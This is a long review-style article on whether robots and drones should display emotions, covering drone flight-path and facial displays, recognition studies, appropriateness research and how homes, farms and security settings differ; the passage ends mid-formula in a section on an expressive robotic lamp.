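# Whether robots and drones should display emotions, and how the answer changes between homes, farms and security work

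## What it means for a machine to display an emotion

An emotional display is any face, movement, sound, light or wording that makes a machine appear to have an emotion. A robot's screen can show a smile, a synthetic voice can sound sorry, and a drone can droop in the air. Engineers can build all of these whether or not the machine feels anything. Most research concerns social robots, which interact with people through social signals such as speech, gaze and gesture. There is less on drones and very little on farm machines. Whether a machine should show emotions is a question of both design and ethics, and the answer may differ between homes, farms and security work.

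A drone with a low battery can send a number to the pilot's controller, or it can fly sluggishly, as if tired. *Why You Want Your Drone to Have Emotions*, an article on drone research in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, argues for flying sluggishly, because a newcomer watching the drone can recognise tired movement without having to look down and interpret a number. Cauchard, Zhai and colleagues also point out in *Emotion Encoding in Human-Drone Interaction* (2016) that everyone nearby can see how the drone flies, while only one person can hold the remote.

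Cauchard's team, based mainly at Stanford University, built such a drone. It flew at 1.1 miles an hour, compared with 7.7 for the team's happy, brave version. It stayed low, wobbled, and waited three seconds before obeying a command. Of the 20 people who watched it over a lawn, 45% first chose one of the team's intended labels (dopey, sad or sleepy) and 30% chose grumpy. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) also reports uneven results for Reachy Mini, a small robot with few moving parts. People could perceive its emotions, but they perceived some emotions much better than others.

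The Stanford team did not ask whether viewers had inferred a low battery from the tired drone's behaviour, so its practical use remains a conjecture. One viewer thought the drone might be "mad or stupid", and a pilot who mistakes a dying battery for disobedience may repeat the command instead of landing. Unlike the number on the screen, the tired behaviour also uses the movements the drone needs for its work, so a three-second delay that is harmless over a lawn could be dangerous beside a power line.

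### Three uses of a display

The tired drone's display shows the state of the machine. Two more of IEEE Spectrum's examples do the same: a drone that looks "scared" when its pilot orders it beyond the controller's range, and one that looks "confused" by a command it cannot interpret. A ground robot that slumped in front of a blocked path would also be showing its state. In all these cases the emotion is a code for a condition, such as a low battery, that anyone can check. A designer could replace the tired drone's droop with a red light and lose little of the information.

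A warm greeting or an apology follows a social convention. Passengers who hear a recorded "we are sorry for the delay" judge whether the words suit the occasion, without concluding that the loudspeaker feels remorse. A machine does not need a human shape to follow such conventions. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* studied several levels of politeness in a mobile robot and a mechanical arm.

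When a companion robot plays "I will miss you" to someone leaving for the weekend, the sentence, taken literally, implies that the robot has an inner life. It is true only if something in the machine will miss that person. No battery level can make it true, and the occasion only partly explains it.

A single display can have several of these uses at once. A robot that drops a glass and apologises reports an error, observes a convention and perhaps suggests regret. The designer does not settle which use prevails, so what the people present come to believe matters at least as much as what the engineer meant. Herdel, Kuzminykh and colleagues (2021), who drew faces for drones, expected the faces both to communicate the drone's state and to elicit particular reactions from people. Some of the Stanford viewers compared their drone to a pet, one of them to "an excited dog". A pilot may read the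 droop as a sign of the battery level while the child next to him feels sorry for the drone.

### Showing, feeling and recognising

Felt emotion is experienced, not just shown. The Stanford drone only displayed exhaustion, which the experimenter selected from a drop-down list on a laptop. The setting changed the drone's speed and path regardless of its battery charge.

The gap between displaying an emotion and feeling one is harder to see in machines that talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on programs that generate fluent text and concludes that emotional or first-person wording does not establish that the program experiences anything. It leaves open whether some future machine could. It cites a 2020 survey in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems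 were conscious, while about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a more recent survey it cites, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they would exist by 2100. These surveys record opinions about AI in general and don't measure consciousness, but they make it reasonable to treat today's emotional displays as only displays.

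Recognising a person's emotion is a separate ability, in which a machine estimates someone's state from their face, voice or movements. *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025) looks for the operator's emotion in the movements of the arm they control. The tired drone doesn't recognise emotions, and a camera that detects sadness need not display any. But a machine could do both, and the same paper suggests that a robot that had inferred a user's sadness could change its display to comfort them. A display that responds to a person's mood has more influence over that person, for good or ill, than one that shows its battery level.

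Apparent feeling can also change how people think a machine should be treated. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) collects earlier studies in which people gave robots more moral consideration when told the robots could feel, and were less willing to sacrifice entities in moral dilemmas when told they had emotions. Being told about feelings is not quite the same as seeing them displayed. The moral consideration people give a machine is also not evidence that it has moral status, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake.

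### Why people respond as if someone were there

Anthropomorphism is the human tendency to attribute human traits to things that are not human. Freire and colleagues distinguish this tendency in the observer from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate addition of names, faces, voices or emotional language to a machine. Very little can trigger it. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Even a drone without a face offers more cues than those shapes. Words can have a similar effect. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with an understanding and empathy that its program did not justify, which researchers still call the ELIZA effect. People may also attribute some mental abilities to a machine without attributing others, such as thinking it can plan without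 thinking it can suffer.

A bolder claim is that people treat computers as social actors even when they do not believe computers are social. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that dealings with computers and television are fundamentally social, and that "thinking will not make it go away". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, wrote that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. On this account, the social response is a reflex that does not require anthropomorphic beliefs, so a person can thank a machine while knowing that it does not care.

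One of the founding experiments, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own performance. Some students then rated the tutor on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, but each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions.

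Reeves and Nass traced the social response to brains that evolved when only living things behaved socially, and thirty years should not have changed that. Heyselaar suspects that novelty produced the original effect, and points to robot tutors for children whose advantage over ordinary teaching faded after three weeks. Her result could also have arisen because participants assumed that the two computers shared data, and so were polite to both. The desktop computer also had no face, voice or name, and never called itself "I", so its failure to elicit politeness is weak evidence of how people would respond to a drone that droops. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another possibility, that people with long experience of machines develop habits specific to machines in place of those they use with each other. A display that gets a reaction in a half-hour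 test may therefore not keep getting it through a year of daily use.

### Trust, deception and manipulation

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it can lead people to rely on the machine when they should not. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. People can also reject automation that could have helped them, as operators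 did with automated controllers in paper mills.

People can calibrate their trust in the drone if its droop tracks the battery's charge, trusting it less as its flying time runs out. A cheerful display at 5% charge would encourage overtrust, and drooping on a full battery would make people trust the drone too little. After an error, a machine may also attempt trust repair, for example by apologising, which can restore people's confidence without making the machine any more reliable.

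Deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief. Emotional deception is the kind that leads people to believe falsely that a machine has emotions. Suppose a drone acts sad to signal a low battery. If it does so when the battery is full, it misleads its pilot about the battery, which is ordinary deception about a machine's state. If the battery really is low, the signal is accurate, but a child who thinks the drone is suffering still holds a false belief. Philosophers dispute whether that counts as deception when nobody intended it. A viewer who enjoys the display without believing that the drone has feelings is not deceived.

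As a working definition, manipulation is steering people by exploiting their emotions or weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds no agreed definition. It says that writers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and that some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery or pressure. Its everyday examples include making someone feel guilty for a preference and heightening a fear to change someone's mind.

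Manipulation differs from deception in that it need not be hidden. People usually notice a guilt trip, but it can still work on them. Cauchard and colleagues imagined a drone that looks sad when its owner has not exercised for too long. The owner may know that the sadness is programmed and still go running to make it stop. Whether this is manipulation or a welcome reminder depends partly on whether the owner asked for it and whether the exercise benefits the owner or a company selling shoes.

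### The parts of a deployment context

Those details belong to the deployment context, meaning the setting, task, people and stakes involved in a machine's work. Research on robots gives a good reason to specify them. *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2020) compares experiments that seem to contradict each other. In one, people hesitated longer to strike a crawling toy when it had a name and a story. In another, people who had worked with a small humanoid robot gave less towards its repair if it had been described in human rather than technical terms, unless the experimenters also mentioned its usefulness for the task. The experiments differed in the robots, the tasks and what the people were there to do.

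Onnasch and Roesler sort such cases by field of application, the robot's task, how close people come to it and the human role, such as supervisor, operator or bystander. Their fields include industry, therapy, and military and police work, but farming has no separate entry. In an earlier scheme, Yanco and Drury (2004) grade tasks by how serious the consequences of failure would be, which they call criticality. Urban search and rescue is rated high, hospital delivery medium and robot soccer low. Onnasch and Roesler's scheme has no categories for consent or profit, both of which an ethical judgement about emotional displays needs to consider.

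Six things, then, can vary from one deployment to the next.

- **Who is present.** A display reaches everyone who can see or hear it, including bystanders, children and people with no training.
- **Whether they chose to be there.** A buyer can return a robot, and an employee or a passer-by usually cannot.
- **How long they are exposed.** Novelty can wear off over weeks, while attachment has time to grow.
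- **What an error costs.** A misread mood may cause a moment's puzzlement or a crash.
- **What role the machine has.** The same frown means one thing on a toy and another on a machine that can refuse entry.
- **Who profits from the display.** It may serve the person looking at it, or the company that wants that person to keep paying.

Setting alone can change how willing people are to use a robot. Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 people a video of a guard robot that checked badges and turned a dazzling strobe light on a man it had refused entry. On a scale from 1 to 5, the viewers' desire to use such a robot averaged 2.00 for the home, 2.40 for a hospital and 3.46 for a military installation. The robot had no face and the researchers did not vary any emotional display, so the ratings apply to the robot as a whole. Setting may also affect an emotion's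 appropriateness, meaning how well people judge a displayed emotion to suit its situation. Herdel and Cauchard, in *Emotion Appropriateness in Human–Drone Interaction*, examined this question in workshops with 30 people.

Homes, farms and security work differ on nearly all six points. In a home, one person may buy the robot, but the whole family lives with it, perhaps for years. Most errors are minor, but some, such as a missed dose of medicine, are serious. People often want the robot partly for company, and its maker may earn more if the owner grows fond of it.

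On a farm, the employer usually chooses the machine and the workers have to accept it. They may spend whole seasons near it, amid noise, dust and heavy moving parts, where misreading a signal can lead to injury. Livestock may also react to its sounds and movements. The farmer profits mainly from the machine's work, so there is less to gain from affection than in a home, and more to gain from a clear sign that the machine is about to turn.

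Security and emergency machines often meet people who did not choose the encounter and may already be frightened, such as a visitor stopped at a gate or a survivor under rubble. The meeting may last only minutes, the machine may have authority, and a mistake can kill someone. A display that calms the survivor may not help the rescue team's pilot, who needs to know how many minutes of flight are left to decide whether the drone can search one more roof.

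## How robots and drones show emotions and how well people read them

A robot or drone's emotional display can calm a survivor or warn a pilot only if that person reads it as the designer intended. The designer chooses an emotion, locates it in a model of emotions, and uses the model to choose physical settings, such as a speed, a posture or the slant of an eyebrow. The observer sees only the resulting movement or appearance and has to guess the emotion. Experiments usually record only this guess, so they leave unclear whether a mistake came from a poor model, a clumsy design or a viewer who did not expect emotions from a drone.

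### Two models of emotion

Many designers start from a list of named emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise six basic emotions in faces: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* (Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of robots without a human shape, published between 2011 and 2021. Nineteen of them used named emotions, most often Ekman's. A list gives designers clear targets but doesn't help them distinguish between, say, contentment and jubilation.

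The alternative is to place emotions in a space with two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). In the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, which is one version of this space, named emotions sit around a circle. Excitement is pleasant and lively, relaxation is pleasant and calm, and sadness is unpleasant and calm. Nine of the 25 studies used such a space, and three of those nine also used a list.

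The two axes of pleasantness and excitement do not separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant, excited states. But an angry machine seems to threaten the viewer, while a frightened one seems about to flee. Some researchers therefore add a third axis, dominance, on which anger scores high and fear low.

### From a point in the space to a posture

A space is practical because its points are numbers, which a program can convert into movement. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAMoR* for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 movable joints and no face. They drew on findings that an open, upright body looks positive, a folded one looks negative, and fast movement looks aroused. Their valence score adds together how widely the arms spread, how high the robot carries its body and how far its trunk leans back. Their arousal score adds the average speed and acceleration of points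 across the body. They first convert each measurement to standard units so that centimetres and degrees can be added together.

The team then rescaled both scores against all the movements in its training collection:

score = 2 × (raw − *q*₁₀) / (*q*₉₀ − *q*₁₀) − 1

Here *q*₁₀ and *q*₉₀ are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the collection. The program cuts off anything beyond −1 or +1. A robot that stoops, holds its arms in and moves slowly scores close to −1 on both axes, in the region of sadness and boredom.

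The system produces new movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. Three separately trained networks guide each step, one towards the requested action, such as waving, one towards the requested valence and one towards the requested arousal. The movement matched the requested action 75% of the time with three networks, but only 48% of the time when the team gave all three instructions to a single network. The system computes 400 milliseconds of movement in 78 milliseconds, so an operator can change the emotion the robot shows in the middle of a wave.

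The finished movements closely matched the commanded valence and arousal, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on each axis. But the team measured the movements with the same formula it had used to define valence and arousal. The correlation therefore shows that the robot stoops when commanded to, but finding out whether a stoop looks sad requires human viewers.

That evidence came from twelve people who watched videos of the robot, each shown beside a neutral version of the same action. Their first choice matched the commanded emotion in 38% of trials, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight options, and their top three choices included it in 85%. In an earlier experiment with human actors, observers were right 44% of the time. Wrong answers tended to be near the right one on the circle, such as "happy" for "excited". People recognized excitement most often (49%) and relaxation least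 often (21%). The neutral clips presumably helped, and a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor won't have one for comparison.

### Emotion in a flight path

A drone has no arms to spread, so Cauchard's team at Stanford, who built the tired drone, had to invent their own way of turning emotions into behavior. They began with eight states based largely on Snow White's dwarfs. They left out anger, which could be dangerous on a machine with exposed propellers, and disgust, which seemed to make little sense for a drone. Five designers then translated each state into speed, height, rotation, reaction time and obedience.

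Several states had nearly identical settings, so the team merged them. Dopey, sleepy and sad became the tired drone. Grumpy and shy became a drone that flew at 4.4 miles an hour, stopped and started, and waited two seconds before obeying. Happy and brave became one that flew high, obeyed at once and did flips. The designers also sketched a scared drone, which hid low and looked around for danger, but did not build it for this experiment.

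After watching each drone perform five tasks, the 20 viewers chose one of eight labels for it. For the happy, brave drone, 90% chose one of the two intended labels. The grumpy, shy drone and the tired drone each scored 45%, so the average that Cauchard and colleagues report is 60%. These figures need correcting for luck. Three of the eight labels counted as correct for the tired drone, so random answers would have scored 37.5%, compared with the actual 45%, or nine of the 20 viewers. Nobody's first choice for it was "sad". The average rose to 85% when the team also counted any further labels that viewers had circled, but circling more labels increases the chance of picking a correct one by luck. The experiment firmly establishes only that people can recognise a happy drone.

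Viewers read some things into the flights that the designers had not intended. One person chose "dopey" for the happy drone because of a slight lag caused by the Wi-Fi connection. Another could not tell whether the wind had affected the movement. Grispino, Lyons and Nguyen (2020), in *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication*, saw a similar effect when they flew three small drones in unsynchronised rectangles meant to convey nothing. Most of their 15 students still saw some intelligence in the pattern. The study concerned intentions, not emotions, but it suggests that it is hard to make a drone seem neutral. If people read moods into lag and wind, designers have to test ordinary flights as well as expressive ones.

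### Faces on drones

Herdel, Kuzminykh and colleagues (2021), in *Elicitation of Emotional Responses to Flying Robots with Facial Expressions*, put cartoon faces on a drone. They based the faces on the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of the muscle movements that make up human expressions, but used only eyes, eyebrows, pupils and a mouth. Each of Ekman's six emotions had a mild, medium and strong version.

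The team ran two online studies with 98 people in each. The first used still pictures. In the second, a simulated drone flew towards the viewer for ten seconds with a neutral face, stopped, and then changed its expression. The percentages are how often people chose the right emotion.

| Emotion shown | Still picture | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 95% | 81% |
| Surprise | 92% | 87% |
| Sadness | 83% | 99% |
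| Anger | 71% | 78% |
| Fear | 62% | 43% |
| Disgust | 29% | not shown |

People misread the drone's disgusted face so often that the team dropped it from the second study. About half of the answers were sadness. The catalogue's version of disgust includes a wrinkled nose, which the drone couldn't show because it had no nose. Its squeezed eyes also misled people, one of whom thought it had "been crying for a while".

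The results for fear are harder to explain. The video study offered eight emotions instead of six, which gave people more ways to be wrong, and some viewers found the idea of a frightened drone implausible. One wrote that it would have to be "a fake fear". Viewers mistook the frightened face for a sad one 24% of the time. More than a third of participants responded to the sad drone by suggesting ways to help it, so a drone that acts afraid to keep people away from a hazard might draw some of them closer.

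Besides naming the drone's emotions, participants made up stories to explain them. One thought the drone looked "like it is in love". Others thought it was reacting to something they had done, or guessed at what had frightened or surprised it. *Drone in love* (2021), the team's fuller account, describes these stories as a way people made sense of the emotions. A drone's face shows an emotion but not its cause, so viewers supply one themselves. A designer who uses a sad face to mean "low battery" therefore risks viewers explaining it some other way.

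### Newer tests, lower scores

Later researchers often cite recognition rates for early robot faces as a standard. People watching videos of Kismet, a robotic head from around 2000, recognised its expressions 77.6% of the time. Adults recognised the expressions of a cruder face 55% of the time. Some of the newest rates are lower, largely because the tests are harder.

The robot Reachy Mini has a mobile head, a rotating base and two antennae, but its face does not move. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, 100 people watched ten short clips of it with sound and chose from a wheel of 20 emotion families, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time. They picked the exact emotion in 30.5% of their answers. They recognised anger 81.8% of the time, interest 62.2% and sadness 55%, but joy only 17.2% and love 1%. Nobody recognised disgust.

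People were better at recognizing the general type of emotion. The label they chose had the right valence (pleasant or unpleasant) 66% of the time and the right arousal (calm or lively) 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even these figures depend on how researchers ask the question. When people chose a word for the sad clip, 98% chose an unpleasant, calm one, but only 17% rated the same clip that way on sliders, because most marked it as intense rather than passive. They may have meant that the sadness was strong rather than lively.

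A more flexible body gives designers more ways to show emotion. *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports a test in which people watched animations of NAO, a small humanoid, and chose an emotion from a list after each one. They recognised sadness, anger and fear more than 80% of the time, but disgust, boredom and surprise only 40% to 55%. Of the two animations of love, one scored above 80% and the other no more than 55%, so a low score may reflect the particular animation rather than the emotion. Disgust is the exception, because people have recognised it poorly on a drone's face, a desktop robot and a humanoid body.

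The way a question is asked can also make a display seem easier to read than it is. People who must choose an emotion will choose one, even if the robot only looked slow. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of confident, curious, hesitant and fearful robot movements, let viewers write in a different state or answer that the movement expressed none. Allowing "none" is closer to ordinary life, where most people who pass a machine are not looking for its mood.

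### Channels, and how rarely anyone tests them at work

Robots most often show emotion through movement, which Wang and colleagues found in 22 of their 25 studies. Eight studies used sound, seven used coloured light, four used facial expressions and four used touch. Many robots combined several of these. The signals mostly follow familiar associations. Designers pair anger with red and sadness with blue, and people hear a falling tone or a slow tempo as sad. Fast movement tends to look excited or angry, while slow or avoiding movement looks sad or afraid.

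Happiness, sadness and anger were generally the easiest emotions to recognise, and fear and disgust were among the hardest. But sadness was the least recognisable emotion in three of the studies. A machine that droops and moves slowly to show sadness can just look slow, and in one experiment nearly half the participants grew bored with slow, repetitive movements.

Only three of the 25 studies built the display into a job the robot was doing. Two concerned voice assistants that set reminders or played music, and the third was Cauchard's drone. Even there, the viewers stood beside the experimenter with nothing to do except watch. A farmworker glancing up from a gate or a firefighter steering a hose has far less attention to spare, and would probably recognize the displays less often than people did in the laboratory.

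### Faces written by a language model

A fixed set of expressions soon becomes repetitive, and someone has to decide when each one should appear. *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) uses language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to create expressions and decide when to show them. Its system for a storytelling robot works in three phases.

1. A model divides the timed text of the story at points where the plot or mood shifts.
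2. A model describes a suitable face for each passage, taking into account the story so far and the faces already used.
3. A model turns each description into program code that moves the eyes, eyelids and mouth of an animated face and changes its colours.

Across 12 stories, the system produced 245 different faces, and all of its code ran without errors. It took about seven minutes to process a 500-word story, so the robot used faces prepared in advance. That delay reflects the GPT-4 models of the time and is a poor guide to the speed of current ones. For live conversation, the team prepared a bank of faces for 13 states, including a neutral one. One model chose from these faces as the person spoke, and another chose the face for the robot's reply.

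Fifteen people listened to the stories and judged that the robot's face suited what it was saying 72% of the time on average. Another 15 talked with the robot and gave 75%. Opinions varied widely, with one story listener answering 20% and another 95%. Several complaints were about how strong the displayed emotion was rather than which emotion it was. One person noticed "a lot of emotion" at the question about what they had eaten, and another found the switch from frown to smile "a bit too timely".

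These percentages measure something easier than recognizing an emotion, because the listeners already knew the mood from hearing the story and only had to judge whether the face suited it. The team also did not compare Xpress with a robot that kept one friendly face throughout, which might have suited much of a pleasant conversation. Xpress's clearest achievement is the variety of its expressions. It works from text alone, so it would miss a sarcastic or trembling voice.

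### The same signal in different situations

The situation can reverse what people take a display to mean. Read (2014), in *A Study of Non-Linguistic Utterances for Social Human-Robot Interaction*, examined the chirps and beeps that robots make in place of words, like those of R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. He found that the emotional tone of the situation, positive or negative, overrode that of the sound. This suggests that a chirp people rate as cheerful by itself would sound unhappy coming from a robot that someone has just kicked. People also agreed more about what a sound conveyed when they knew the situation, and they preferred such sounds alongside speech rather than instead of it.

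How well people read an emotion also depends on the action being performed. In the experiment with human actors that Pan's team used for comparison, observers recognised anger in every throwing clip but in only a quarter of the walking ones. Pan's robot provides some evidence against this. When it punched or kicked with a pleasant emotion, viewers still chose a pleasant word first in 85% of trials, though they could compare the movement with a neutral punch shown next to it.

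Wiltgen, Beer and colleagues (2010), in *The Interplay of Context and Emotion for Non-Anthropomorphic Robots*, tested how people recognised emotions in the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, and how context affected this. They did so because it was unclear how a household robot should show emotion across the situations it would meet. For example, a Roomba backing slowly away from a table leg could look frightened, dejected or merely blocked, and people would have to judge mostly from the table leg. Wang's team describe one experiment in which recognition improved dramatically once a robot showed its emotions in a fitting context.

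Designers therefore can't assume that people will read a display tested in an empty room the same way elsewhere. For example, a rising tone that sounds welcoming when a gate opens may not sound welcoming when the gate stays shut.

### Distance, noise and poor light

Drone faces are harder to read from a distance. Cauchard's team rejected them partly because drones fly further from people than ground robots usually stand, and partly because the viewer will not always see the front. At 30 metres, a face ten centimetres wide looks little more than a third as wide as the full moon, and an eyebrow one centimetre long would be close to the smallest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. Herdel's participants saw the drone's face on their own screens, so their 95% recognition rate for joy is a close-range result.

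A flight path is visible from much further away, and from every side, but wind can alter it. The gentle movements that distinguish sad from sleepy will probably become unreadable before flips and fast turns do. A drone could also project its message onto a nearby surface. In *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026), people rated a projection at the crossing slightly higher than a screen carried by the drone, but they were rating the whole experience, and the displays concerned safety rather than emotion.

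People can hear a sound without looking up from their work, but rotors, engines and sirens can drown it out, and ear protection can block it. The Reachy Mini clips had sound, and the researchers told participants to use speakers or headphones. Some participants said they relied on movement or voice to identify the emotion, so the robot's 30.5% score might well be lower beside a tractor.

Darkness or smoke hides a machine's stooped or drooping posture unless something illuminates it. A glowing face or lamp is easy to see at night but can wash out in direct sun. A lamp may also have little except colour and rhythm to convey an emotion. Red may suggest anger on a toy, but people are more likely to take it for a tail light on a vehicle at night.

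## When people find a displayed emotion appropriate

People can easily recognise a displayed emotion and still think it wrong for the occasion. If a hospital robot grins while announcing a six-hour wait, patients may recognise the expression but find it inappropriate. Researchers therefore need to test appropriateness separately from recognition, but until recently few roboticists did.

### Emotions that a situation calls for

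In *Emotion Expression in HRI*, Fischer, Jung and colleagues (2019) argue that people often show an emotion because the situation calls for it, whether or not they feel it. Bowlers, for example, tend to smile when they turn to face their team-mates, not when the ball hits the pins. Listeners to a story make much the same faces as the teller, but measurements of skin, heartbeat and facial muscles follow different patterns in the two. The teller is most aroused as the climax approaches, while listeners are most aroused when the story is ambiguous and they can't yet tell whether to look pleased or dismayed.

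The bowler may well be delighted, and the timing shows only that delight alone does not produce the smile. But a robot feels no delight, so the social rule alone could determine when it displays it. On this view, a designer should start from what is happening, such as a greeting or a refusal, and ask which emotion people expect at that point. The Stanford team that built the tired drone instead started with a state of the machine and a movement to express it.

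Fischer and colleagues searched the papers of one human-robot interaction conference from 2006 to 2017 and found 27 full papers on robots' emotional expressions. In 24 of them, the researchers assumed that the display itself determined how people would read it. Eleven, including the paper on the Stanford drone, treated expressions as reflections of the robot's internal state. Only two treated the situation as an important reason for a robot to show one emotion rather than another. Fischer's team devised these categories while arguing for its own view, and 27 papers from one conference are a small sample, but reclassifying a few papers would not reverse the imbalance.

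Fischer's team tested the idea with robot greetings. In an earlier study of 332 greetings, the neutral kind that people use with strangers lasted about 0.2 seconds, and the kind they use with friends and family lasted two to four times as long. To make Keepon, a small toy-like robot, sound warm, the team stretched the final syllables of its greeting from about 170 milliseconds to about 320. Thirty-six people on a tour of the laboratory met two Keepons, first John and then Jim. Some heard the long, warm greeting from John and the short one from Jim, and the others heard the reverse.

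The warm greeting did not significantly change how people rated John, but it clearly raised their ratings of Jim. On a seven-point scale, Jim's politeness averaged 5.32 with the warm greeting and 3.92 with the short one. Friendliness averaged 5.36 against 4.31, and people's wish to talk to the robot again averaged 4.77 against 3.23.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that people treated Jim as a witness to their first conversation, so a greeting for acquaintances became appropriate. Some visitors answered Jim with "still fine", as though it had overheard them. The researchers also say that the first robot may have been too novel for people to notice its vowels, or that people may have had nothing to compare it with.

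The team gives too little weight to the contrast between the two robots' greetings. Everyone heard John's greeting just before Jim's, and one was always warm and the other short, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a well-timed greeting from the effect of contrast. John's ratings also didn't fall when it greeted people warmly, although they should have fallen somewhat if people think such warmth should be reserved for acquaintances. The team made twelve comparisons, one for each of six ratings of two robots. After a strict correction for that number, only the differences in politeness and in the wish to talk again remain significant.

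In the team's other experiment, an online survey, 372 people each chose one of four kinds of chocolate for an imaginary year's supply, then watched a video of a robot breaking the bad news that their choice was unavailable. In one version the robot gave only the facts. In the other it began "Oh, I'm really sorry" and added "unfortunately", "I'm afraid" and a second "sorry". People rated the sympathetic robot as friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging. It also said more, so its extra effort, rather than the emotion, may explain some of the difference.

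The researchers had noticed that Danish shop assistants often just say that they don't have a product, while German ones would express sympathy. In the survey, the 40 Danish speakers found the sympathetic robot more formal. Sympathy made no difference to how formal the robot seemed to speakers of German, English or other languages. Two people can feel equally sorry but have learned different ways of showing it, so Fischer and colleagues go too far when they argue that expressions would not vary between cultures if they came from emotional states. The cause of the difference hardly matters to a designer. If the result holds in a larger sample than these 40 people, who were split between two videos, an apology written to sound warm to German speakers may sound stiff to Danish speakers.

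### Drones in emergencies and entertainment

Drones are too new for people to have settled social rules about how they should behave. Herdel and Cauchard (2024), in *Crafting for Emotion Appropriateness in Affective Robotics*, warn that choosing a fitting emotion for a drone is not trivial. They had already held six workshops on the question, in which 30 people considered seven emotional states across six kinds of drone, some for emergencies and some for entertainment. The participants judged each emotional state appropriate in some situations and inappropriate in others.

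Whether a displayed emotion is appropriate depends on the task and the moment as much as on the sector. Joy suits a drone filming a birthday party but would be offensive on one hovering over a car crash, although it might be fitting there once rescuers find the driver alive. A drone showing fear beside a leaking tanker could help keep bystanders back, but the same display would risk causing panic if the drone were leading people out of a burning building. A rule that assigned one set of emotions to all "emergency drones" would therefore get some of these cases wrong.

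The workshops led the two researchers to recommend a broad range of emotions, attention to how emotions unfold over time, and a neutral expression. A machine can show a neutral face when no emotion would suit or when it has not yet identified what has happened. But people can read meaning into neutrality too. Fischer and colleagues describe a father whose calm while listening to his daughter's emotional story implied that she was overreacting. A drone that shows a neutral face to a crying survivor could likewise seem calm or callous.

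The strength of a displayed emotion also has to fit the situation, as complaints about Antony and colleagues' robot faces suggested. If a parcel is ten minutes late, it is reasonable for a drone to display sadness, but devastation is too strong.

Herdel and Cauchard used the OCC model, named after its creators Ortony, Clore and Collins, to choose a drone's emotions less by taste. The model links features of a situation to emotions. Roughly, an event that furthers someone's goals produces joy, and the prospect of one that damages them produces fear. They mapped the model's categories onto four emotions that people can recognise on a drone, and made two films of about three and a half minutes, one with emotions that suited the situation and one with emotions that didn't. In an online study with 100 people, attitudes to the drone's emotions differed significantly between the films.

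An advantage of the model is that critics can inspect and dispute each step. It also requires the designer to decide whose goals count. When a security drone finds an intruder, this is good for the guard and bad for the intruder, and both can see the drone's face. If the intruder turns out to be a lost child, satisfaction is no longer appropriate even for the guard.

Displaying an appropriate emotion can improve people's opinion of a machine's other qualities. *Exploring the Effects of Emotion Appropriateness on User Perception* (Herdel, Parmet and Cauchard, 2025) compared appropriate with inappropriate emotions on a delivery drone in an online study of 97 people. An emotion counted as appropriate if it suited what was happening in the delivery. When the emotions were appropriate, people rated the drone a better interaction partner, more socially competent and more human-like. They also rated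 it easier to use and more useful, so those ratings partly reflected its emotional displays and not just how well it delivered parcels.

The differences were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may still be small. A manufacturer would need to know their size to decide whether a face was worth its cost and weight. Comparing fitting with ill-fitting emotions also doesn't show whether a delivery drone should display any emotion, because ill-fitting emotions might make a drone worse than an ordinary one while fitting emotions made it no better. Testing that would require a comparison with an expressionless drone.

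People judge a displayed emotion by the robot's role, but the emotion can also change what they think that role is. *Anthropomorphism and Affective Perception* describes an online study in which 98 people saw drones in different emotional states. The emotion shown affected which traits and roles people attributed to the drone, and some emotions were more acceptable than others. Suppose people see a joyful drone as a pet and an angry one as a guard. It would then be hard to say whether anger suits the drone, because the anger affects what kind of drone they think it is.

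### Social and practical tasks in one home

Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, kept the setting constant and varied the task. The team, at Apple, built a desk lamp on a robotic arm, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.*, and filmed it helping someone at home. Their framework gives each possible path of movement a score:

total = *F* + *γE*

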